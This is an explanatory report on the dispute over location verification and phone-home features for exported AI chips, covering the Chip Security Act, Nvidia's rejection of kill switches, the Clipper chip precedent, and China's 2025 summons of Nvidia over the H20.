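# Industry and Foreign-Government Objections to Phone-Home Features in AI Chips

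## What does it mean for an AI chip to phone home?

A phone-home feature is any function by which a chip or its software sends reports to a remote server. AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), built to train and run AI models. Some US lawmakers want exported AI chips to report their identity, location and condition so that the government can detect smuggling and tampering. Their main proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require ways to verify the location of exported AI chips. Nvidia, US trade associations and the Chinese government have objected, raising concerns about backdoors (hidden or unauthorised ways into a system), kill switches (functions that let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely) and untested technology. Much of the dispute is about what a chip's report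 contains and what its recipient can do with it.

### Why Washington wants the reports

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips in 2022 to limit China's supply of the most advanced ones. The rules target data-centre parts such as Nvidia's H100, not the graphics cards in gaming PCs, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls.

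Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation forbids. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, so smugglers seldom need to steal anything. A shipment may hold a handful of GPUs or 10,000. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*.

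Diversion is easy to miss because of how the chips are sold. Nvidia sells to some customers directly, but many chips pass through server builders, a few big distributors and various small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that neither Nvidia nor a server builder is responsible for a later resale unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

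Nobody has a good count of the chips diverted this way. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 100,000 GPUs in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million, according to AI Frontiers. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site, cites a later estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, potentially a third of China's computing capacity. Nvidia's figure is far lower. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from October 2026, a spokesperson put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". That figure is not comparable with the other two, because court cases count only the chips that prosecutors have traced. Even half of one percent could be many chips, since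 the spokesperson said tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries, and half of one percent of 20 million is 100,000.

The diversion of AI chips is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was still saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, called diversion indisputable. On 3 December 2026 Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed "our customer's customer's customer", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

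BIS has few ways to check where exported chips are. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. The surest tool is a visit, in which an inspector compares serial numbers in the data centre with the export records. But those records cover everything a buyer has received over time, so they do not show what is in the racks today. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. American authorities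 have also hidden trackers in selected server shipments, according to a Reuters report relayed by Crouse (2025) in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. That works for a few suspect shipments, but not for all chip exports.

If a chip signed its own reports with a secret key, forged labels would no longer work, because a forger would need highly specialised tools to copy the key out of the silicon.

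### One check-in, step by step

A check-in is one scheduled report from a chip to a verifier, the party whose server receives and judges it. The report relies on remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed statement that proves its identity and the state of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). Nvidia already offers this to its customers. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud server that checks evidence from a GPU against trusted values and returns a signed verdict. A company that rents a GPU in someone else's building can use the service to check that the chip is genuine and its software is unaltered. Under a phone-home rule, the same technology would be used to inform a regulator rather than the chip's user.

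Two documents with the same title explain how to add location to this: IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report of 2024, and an unsigned design note, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that builds on it. Put together with Nvidia's existing procedure, a check-in runs like this:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that it will use only once (a nonce). An owner who has recorded an old reply cannot send it again, because the old reply contains the wrong number.
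2. The chip measures its own firmware and its driver, the software through which the host computer controls it. A measurement is a short cryptographic fingerprint, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce with its secret key. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange with a distant server themselves, so the host computer's ordinary processor, the CPU, passes the message on. The design note insists that the CPU only relay signed messages and never produce them.
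4. The verifier checks the chip's identity. It follows the chip's certificate back to the manufacturer, asks whether the manufacturer has revoked it, and tests the signature against it.
5. The verifier checks the chip's state by comparing the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls these the "golden" measurements. The result, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out field by field, records among other things whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements agree.
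6. Landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places, time the chip's replies to a run of short signals, or pings. The design note suggests about 20 pings and keeps only the fastest round trip, because traffic on the network can slow a reply but cannot speed it up.

In a forum post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who studied Nvidia's code lists the steps up to the comparison with reference values, in much the same order. Only the timing is new, and Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have already tried a rudimentary version of it on H100 chips.

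### From delay to distance

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let t be the time between the landmark's ping and the arrival of the reply, v the speed of the signal, and d the distance from the landmark to the chip. Then

d ≤ t·v/2

If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 4,000 km through fibre. That distance covers the journey out and back, so the chip is at most 2,000 km from the landmark and may be much closer.

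The formula gives only a maximum distance. An owner who wants to hide a chip can delay the reply or route it indirectly, but this increases t and therefore the maximum distance, so the chip looks as if it could be farther away. To make it look nearer, the owner would have to return the reply faster than the signal can travel. Preparing the reply in advance does not help if each ping carries a fresh random number. A chip in Beijing, some 4,300 km from Kuala Lumpur, needs at least 43 milliseconds to answer a landmark there through fibre, which is too slow to support papers that place it near Kuala Lumpur.

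Radio and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier can use that speed in the formula. The 20-millisecond reply then allows a distance of up to 3,000 km instead of 2,000, a limit that no technology can beat. However, more chips then fail to prove that they are where they should be. IAPS tried this with real ping times and thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

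Ordinary internet routing causes much of the imprecision. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travelled 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. If the reply took the same route, the formula would place the sender somewhere within 11,050 km, which is correct but too broad to be very useful.

Several landmarks do better than one, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Many systems go further and calculate a most likely position, but that estimate carries a weaker guarantee. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Nearby locations are even harder to tell apart. The owner of a chip that is in Kaliningrad but should be in Gdansk, about 100 km away, could easily stretch the estimate to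 cover both cities. If a system is calibrated on ordinary traffic, private "dark" fibre can also make a chip seem closer than it is, because the fibre avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet.

### Four functions that the dispute merges

An AI chip could report its identity and state, its location, or its workloads, or it could stop working on someone else's command. A manufacturer can build any one of these features without the others, though disabling a chip based on its location requires a way to find that location.

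A report on identity and state shows which chip sent it and whether the chip's firmware and driver match the approved versions. It contains nothing about the owner's data.

Checking a chip's location adds only timing data. This shows the general area where the chip is, and CSET doubts that it could be precise to less than about 20 km, even in good conditions, El Español reports. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the idea, told AI Frontiers that the method "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip".

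A phone-home feature could also report workloads by sending telemetry, which is operating data such as a machine's temperature and load. An outsider could infer from this data how hard the owner is working the hardware. The check-in does not need telemetry, but real products can combine the two. The software that Nvidia was preparing in December 2025 would both measure computing performance and estimate location, according to TRT World. Telemetry can also leak without any government involvement. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 GPUs worldwide through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava could see the chips' exact models and that nearly 60% of them were idle.

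Disabling a chip is different from having it report information. A kill switch disables a chip on a remote command, and geofencing disables it when it leaves an approved area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes a system that tells a regulator where a chip is from a chip that finds its own position and restricts itself. The Chip Security Act falls into the reporting category. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of the bill, points out that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

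*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report in which the Chinese regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". The claim is wrong as a description of the bill, but it has some basis as a worry about what might follow. The design note suggests that chips might one day slow down or switch off after failed checks. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require an advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

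### Abnormal reports and missed ones

Tamper monitoring means watching a chip's reports, and their absence, for signs that someone has altered or moved it. A report is abnormal if it fails a check because the firmware does not match, the nonce is wrong, the round-trip time has suddenly changed, or the area where the chip could be has grown to cover half the globe. An abnormal report or a missed check-in can have an innocent cause, such as a rerouted cable or a power cut, so the design note proposes flagging a chip only when suspicious readings persist over hours or days. Missed check-ins are harder to interpret, because a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or offline cannot report. Exported chips also send no reports in transit, which is typically when smuggling takes place, according to Transformer.

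### The dispute from May 2025 to December 2026

- 9 May 2025: Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act; AI Frontiers dates the House version to 15 May.
- July 2025: The White House's AI Action Plan backs exploring location verification, while trade associations, Transformer reports, urge a House committee to reconsider the bill.
- July 2025: The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summons Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.
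- Early August 2025: Nvidia publicly rejects backdoors, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that a White House official has confirmed talks about better location tracking.
- 9 December 2025: Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reveals that Nvidia has built optional location software.
- March 2026: The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recalls.
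- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes the bill unanimously, Avellar and Grunewald note.
- 12 November 2026: Huang resigns after reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese business executive; WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) says that the board reinstated him 11 days later.
- 13 November 2026: Press reports carry Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking.
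- 17 November 2026: The Commerce Department announces limits on advanced chip shipments to Southeast Asia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.
- 30 November 2026: Nvidia says that it will require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.
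- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee while several lawmakers seek to attach the chip bills to the annual defence bill.

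## What did Nvidia reject in August 2025, and does its argument hold?

Nvidia published its objection on 5 August 2025 in a short blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, soon after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over its H20 chip. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies him as a former US government cybersecurity official. HotHardware, in *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, interpreted the post as a response to US lawmakers as well as to Beijing.

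Reber says Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not" have kill switches or backdoors, and that a control built into every chip would be a gift to hackers. He argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not to create them. He accepts software that monitors a chip if it is optional and the owner knows about it and agrees to it.

Reber says he objects to hardware that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". The post does not mention location verification, remote attestation or the Chip Security Act. He uses the word "spyware" in the title and again near the end but never defines it. His argument is mostly about remote shutdown, so it is unclear whether it applies to a chip that only sends information back.

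### Was anyone proposing a kill switch?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification. It does not call for disabling chips, but several other proposals would disable or limit them. According to HotHardware, Representative Foster wanted diverted chips to be unable to boot. IAPS had suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day lock or throttle chips remotely. In June 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) described chips that would stop working unless they could prove they were near a trusted landmark.

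The Chip Security Act left open the possibility of a kill switch. Section 4(b) of the Senate version ordered the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, cites this section and concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, which goes well beyond a study. CAIS Action Fund overstates the opposite case when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it relies on only governs how the bill may be read, so a manufacturer could still build one and Congress could still ask for one later.

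### Nvidia's word, and the law

Nvidia's claim that its GPUs have no kill switch rests on the company's word. Reber is in a position to know, but he also has a strong commercial reason to deny that one exists. He lists independent validation among the right ways to secure a product, yet he cites none for this claim. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, notes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. This is weak support, because a company could build a kill switch and never use it.

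China's accusation is no better documented. On 17 August 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN wrote in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* that tracking mechanisms had "reportedly already been found in some U.S. exports". This may refer to the trackers that American authorities hid in server shipments. If so, it has no bearing on Nvidia's design, because those trackers were not part of the chips.

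Reber's legal claim is the weakest of the four. He names no statute, and his examples are Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that researchers discovered and governments and industry then worked to remove. Those flaws were unintended, so they are weak evidence about a function that a legislature orders. He also writes that everybody accepted the principle until recently. But the US government promoted the Clipper chip, his own main example, in 1993, and since 1994 US law has required telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

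Congress can change the law, so the claim works better as advice to lawmakers. The bill's drafters had already followed some of that advice. CSIS notes that the Commerce Secretary would have to ensure that the required mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities, though it qualifies this with "in theory".

What remains is the security claim, and for that Reber relies on history.

### The Clipper chip

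In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the government announced the new chip, called Clipper, in April 1993. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a State Department licence. Products with Clipper could be exported freely, which gave manufacturers an incentive to use it. Blaze (2011), who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, gives an insider's account in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

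The method was key escrow, which means that a third party keeps a copy of the key. Each Clipper chip had its own permanent unit key, and the government held a copy. Each call had a temporary session key, which encrypted the conversation. Before two chips could talk, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

LEAF = E_F(serial number, E_U(K), checksum)

Here K is the session key, E_U is encryption with the chip's unit key, and E_F is encryption with a "family key" that all the chips shared. The serial number took 32 bits, the encrypted session key 80 and the checksum 16, for a total of 128.

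Police with a wiretap would record the LEAF together with the call. They would use the family key to open the LEAF and read the serial number, then take that number to two escrow agencies, which each held one share of the unit key. The police would combine the shares into the unit key, use it to recover K, and decrypt the call.

Blaze tested whether a caller could send a false LEAF, using sample cards from the NSA that contained a related chip. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a LEAF as valid, but it could test only the checksum. It had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key was the right one. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. A caller could try random strings on their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string with the call. The other party would hear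 everything normally, but the police could not recover the session key from the LEAF.

The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page, and Blaze (1994) published it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that private companies could use it "on a strictly voluntary basis".

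The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users escape the wiretap but did not let outsiders listen to anyone. Accounts of Clipper in the chip debate tend to blur this distinction. Reber writes vaguely of flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor".

AT&T was the only company to build a full product on the system. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end of key escrow, but that it would have failed anyway. The database of keys was a very attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. By the end of the 1990s, the government had relaxed the export rules and given up.

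### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with Clipper is strongest for schemes that centralize control over many machines. Clipper's designers split each unit key between two agencies to limit the danger, but the government still had to guard a collection of keys that could have decrypted every Clipper conversation. Anyone who held the shutdown key for every exported GPU would face the same problem.

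In both cases, the person holding the device may also want to defeat the mechanism, a similarity Reber leaves out. A smuggler with a diverted GPU, like Blaze's dishonest caller, needs to send something that looks valid but tells the authorities nothing useful. Guessing would not work against a check-in, because the verifier tests a full digital signature instead of a 16-bit checksum. The smuggler would have to steal the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes on-chip location attestation as technically straightforward but likely to have security vulnerabilities, mainly because other chips could use an extracted key to pose as the original. This weakness is a serious problem for a regulator, but it does not harm an honest owner's security.

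Where the comparison fails is in what the message contains. The basic check-in has this form:

report = S(nonce, firmware and driver measurements)

S stands for the chip's signature. The LEAF contains K, so anyone who can open the LEAF can read the conversation. But the report contains no key to the owner's data, so a thief could not use stolen reports to decrypt that data.

CAIS Action Fund makes this point too, and adds that location checks would need no new hardware and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper used secret algorithms. Openness matters because outside researchers can examine a published design. The lack of new hardware matters less, because attackers often break into software, and a badly written update can make a previously secure GPU vulnerable.

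Clipper's commercial failure is also a poor precedent for AI chips. Buyers could refuse Clipper because software gave them strong encryption for almost nothing, but buyers of advanced AI chips have no such substitute. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically".

Nvidia also can't yet argue, as Blaze can, that the government never needed the feature. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for the year before he wrote, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases. It never kept them from getting the evidence, because they found other ways to get it. BIS has inspections and a few hidden trackers, but diversion has continued.

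### What security specialists have said

In June 2026, security engineer Alec Muffett rejected the Chip Security Act in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, calling it an arms-export rule for AI, "done worse", that would invite both supply-chain attacks and attacks like Salt Typhoon. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder corrupts a product or an update before it reaches the customer. Salt Typhoon was a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into US telephone companies and reached systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon is a better precedent for Nvidia's case than Clipper, because foreign spies exploited access that the law had required.

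The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which has long opposed encryption backdoors, makes the argument at more length. It says that an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could learn where chips in government, military and other sensitive systems are, or could use the mechanism to break in and disable them. It also warns that old chips would keep the mechanism, and any flaws in it, after newer designs came out. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* says that "call home" features would immediately become a vulnerability, though its author is a government-relations strategist, not a security researcher.

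In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that software experts thought Nvidia could verify locations without compromising its products' security. Grunewald of IAPS and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Transformer that modern GPUs already have what they need to prove their identity. Both have a stake in the idea, since IAPS has proposed location verification and Petrie has proposed hardware that could enforce limits on chips. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, relayed the Chinese accusation against Nvidia without judging it. One of his readers asked how a GPU that sits inside a computer and does not handle networking could receive a shutdown command.

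None of these people reports having attacked a working check-in system. Much of their disagreement comes from picturing different systems, and asking what an intruder would gain at each point makes it clearer.

### If an attacker takes over the reporting agent

The reporting agent is the program on the host computer that passes the GPU's signed statements to the verifier. If that is all it can do, an intruder who controls it can learn the chip's identity and its firmware and driver versions, which might show that the machine still has a known flaw. The intruder can also block the reports, making an honest owner look suspicious. They cannot forge a valid report, because the secret key stays inside the GPU, or use the agent to reach the owner's models or data, because it has no permission to read them.

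A real agent may have more rights than it needs. If it runs with administrator privileges, an intruder who takes it over gets those privileges too, even if the program is called "read-only". The traffic also always runs both ways, since the verifier has to send a nonce and the landmark servers have to send their pings. Any program that accepts data from the internet can have a bug in the code that reads it, but one that accepts only a random number of fixed length gives an attacker very little opportunity to exploit such a bug.

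Updates are the bigger danger, because if the manufacturer can replace the agent without asking the owner, whoever breaks into the update server can turn it into any program they like. This is the supply-chain attack that worries Muffett. Owners can protect themselves by approving each update, running the agent with minimal permissions and using a firewall to block all its other connections. Data centres already take such precautions with other monitoring software, so an agent that allows them would add a small risk to one that operators already manage.

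### If an attacker takes over the verifier's server

The server holds records from thousands of chips, which makes it a better target. An intruder would get a list of chips with their owners, firmware versions and approximate locations, which CAIS Action Fund says are accurate to about 50 miles. This reveals little about a commercial data centre whose address is public, but the number of chips at a military or intelligence site could be sensitive by itself, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy has a point about those sites.

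Nvidia's argument assumes that every chip of a given type phones home, including those in the United States. A manufacturer that supplies the function as software can switch it on for exported chips only. CAIS Action Fund adds that under the bill the data would stay with the companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The government would not routinely receive the data, but attackers could still target the companies' servers.

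The intruder could also change the verdicts, making a smuggled chip in China appear to be in Malaysia or a rival's chips appear to be missing. That would damage export enforcement and might lead to an inspection of an honest company. It would not stop the chips from computing unless someone had set them to shut down based on the verdicts.

Customers who rent GPUs also rely on remote attestation. If the same server verified both their attestation reports and a regulator's check-ins, an intruder in that server might persuade those customers to trust a machine with altered firmware. That risk exists today, without any phone-home rule, but the check-ins would make the server a more tempting target. Running the two services separately would avoid the added risk.

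### If an attacker takes over a channel that accepts commands

Reber's argument holds here. If chips have a working kill switch, an attacker who steals the signing key or breaks into the control server can disable every chip that obeys that key or server. The owners cannot stop this, because the switch exists to override them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that lives could be at risk if safety products or health care depended on the chips and the surrounding systems could not fail safely.

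Reber lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems, casino machines and game consoles among the uses of Nvidia GPUs. This list is broader than the bill, which covers only export-control categories for advanced chips and the systems that contain them. But the argument doesn't depend on the longer list, because a simultaneous shutdown of the data-centre chips alone would be a disaster for the hospitals, banks and cloud companies that rely on them.

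The chip's position inside a computer, which Schneier's reader raised, offers some protection, because a kill-switch command would have to pass through the host and an owner could block it. But a smuggler could block it too. Designers can get around this by making a chip that works only while it keeps receiving permission. Foster's planned licence check takes this approach.

Permission systems have a different weakness, because an attacker can stop a chip by cutting off its permission, without sending it a command. If a chip must prove every few minutes that it is near a landmark, anyone who can take the landmark offline or cut the data centre's cable can stop it. Longer licences would delay the effect. The Center describes a proposal by the research organisation RAND for offline licences that allow a certain amount of processing before the owner must renew them, which would give owners time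 to react to an attack on the issuer. But smugglers with a stolen signing key could issue their own licences, and an issuer under political pressure could refuse to renew.

### Knowledge and consent

Reber accepts that Nvidia runs software that inspects its customers' machines. He lists diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, all "with the user's knowledge and consent". He also accepts functions such as "find my phone", because the owner can choose whether to use them. He compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

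His standard requires that the user know about the function, agree to it, and be able to refuse and control it. A mandatory check-in would meet only some of these conditions. The owner would know about it because the law would be public, and would agree to it in the sense that anyone agrees to the conditions of a purchase. But the owner could not refuse it and keep the chip compliant.

Advocates of the bill have passed over the difference between optional and mandatory features. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", omitting the word "optional" from the start of Reber's sentence. Without it, the quotation seems to approve a mandatory feature, which Reber's wording does not cover.

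Yet the advocates have a good reason for wanting the feature to be mandatory. "Find my phone" works because the owner wants to find the phone, but a smuggler will not volunteer to have a diverted chip tracked. If the feature is optional, a missing report means little, because an honest customer may have turned it off. Nvidia has since moved away from the strict version of its own standard through its Fleet Intelligence rule for overseas cloud providers.

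Consent is also a poor test of security. Clipper was a backdoor even though NIST called it voluntary and the government had announced it publicly, so buyers could know about the wiretap function and agree to it. CAIS Action Fund defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access", which would exclude Clipper, although the same page calls Clipper's access a backdoor. Clipper was dangerous because of the access it gave. Similarly, making a check-in mandatory does not make it less secure. It takes a choice away from the owner, and people may object to that for reasons of property, privacy or national sovereignty without claiming that anyone could break in.

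### Which functions the argument rules out

Reber's argument holds against a remote kill switch in commercial chips. It also holds against geofencing that stops a chip soon after it loses contact with a landmark, because an attacker could cause that loss on purpose.

Nvidia's argument weakens the case for long-lived operating licences but doesn't settle it. The licences would give owners time to respond to an attack, but they would still depend on one issuer and one signing key. The argument also weakens the case for reporting workloads. Sharma points out that telemetry does not shut down a chip itself, but supplies data that some other function may act on. Still, an intruder would learn much more about a business from detailed operating data than from a chip's location, and finding smuggled chips does not require that data. The argument also weakens the case for any agent that the manufacturer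 can update without the owner's approval, whatever the agent reports.

Nvidia's argument hardly applies to signed reports of identity, firmware and approximate location, provided that the agent sending them has few rights and accepts no commands. The strongest remaining objection is that the reports would make it easier to introduce something worse, as the proposals for locking and licensing chips show. A regulator with a live list of chips and a working connection to each would have less left to build if it wanted to lock them or shut them down. But a government determined to have a kill switch could order one through a firmware update even without the reports, because Nvidia already writes and signs the firmware that its GPUs run. Whether Washington would stop at reports depends on its intentions, and Chinese regulators had already raised a similar question with Nvidia.

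## Why did Chinese regulators question Nvidia about the H20?

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the security risks of the H20, an AI chip designed for Chinese buyers. The regulator's suspicion came largely from American statements. US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American experts had reportedly called the technology mature. The CAC wanted to know whether chips already on sale in China included this technology.

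### A chip built to fit the export rules

Nvidia created the H20 in late 2023 as a weaker chip it could still sell in China after the United States tightened its limits on AI chips. According to 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, the H20 had 15 to 30% of the H100's performance and brought in 80% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

The US government changed its policy on the H20 three times in 2025. In April the Trump administration began to require an export licence "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). Nvidia eventually wrote down $4.5 billion of H20 stock, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*. In mid-July the administration dropped the block and Nvidia announced that sales would resume. Strong Chinese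 demand led Nvidia to order another 300,000 chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025). In August Trump agreed with Nvidia and its rival AMD that the US government would take 15% of the revenue from some of their chip sales in China.

American officials defended the July decision as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers, which gave Beijing little reason to welcome it. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the sales would keep China from taking the lead in making the best chips (鄭, *國家互聯網信息辦約談英偉達 涉H20算力晶片漏洞後門安全風險*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after those remarks, according to the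 Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). China's commerce ministry denied ever asking for the chip back.

On 21 July, ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that foreign chips, smart devices or software might contain deliberate backdoors, through which a manufacturer could switch on a camera or collect data remotely. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The passages that Geopolitechs translates do not mention Nvidia.

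### What the notice alleged

In its brief notice, the CAC claimed that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light, without identifying who found them. It gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for advanced export chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions, and US AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

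The CAC named neither the lawmakers nor the experts. The lawmakers are easy to identify, since Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025), a briefing for subscribers, links the summons to a tracking bill that Representative Foster proposed the same month. The experts are harder to identify. Foster had said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already had location technology, but he is a lawmaker, and he was not talking about shutdown.

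The Chinese wording, which 鄭 reproduces, is more careful than most accounts of it. A "mature" technology may be one that Nvidia could easily build, or one that its chips already contain. The H20 appears only later, in the request for an explanation, so the CAC did not state that the H20 contains a tracker or an off switch. English-language reports went further. The one Schneier quoted describes the chips as already having location tracking, and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) describes both technologies as built into the H20.

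The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the "vulnerability and backdoor security risks" of the H20 chips it sold in China and to submit supporting material. The notice does not specify what material would be enough. Nvidia had to prove that the chips were free of these risks, which is difficult for any company whose customers cannot inspect its designs.

### The laws behind the summons

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law without giving article numbers. Geopolitechs identifies three likely articles. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law lets officials summon the head of a network operator when they discover a significant security risk. Article 44 of the Data Security Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law grant similar powers over organisations that process data.

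These provisions fit Nvidia only loosely, because it sells the H20 while its Chinese customers run the networks and process the data. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better, since it covers companies that fail to fix or report flaws in their products. Its fines run from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $7,000 to $70,000, which would hardly matter to Nvidia. A summons does not usually count as a penalty.

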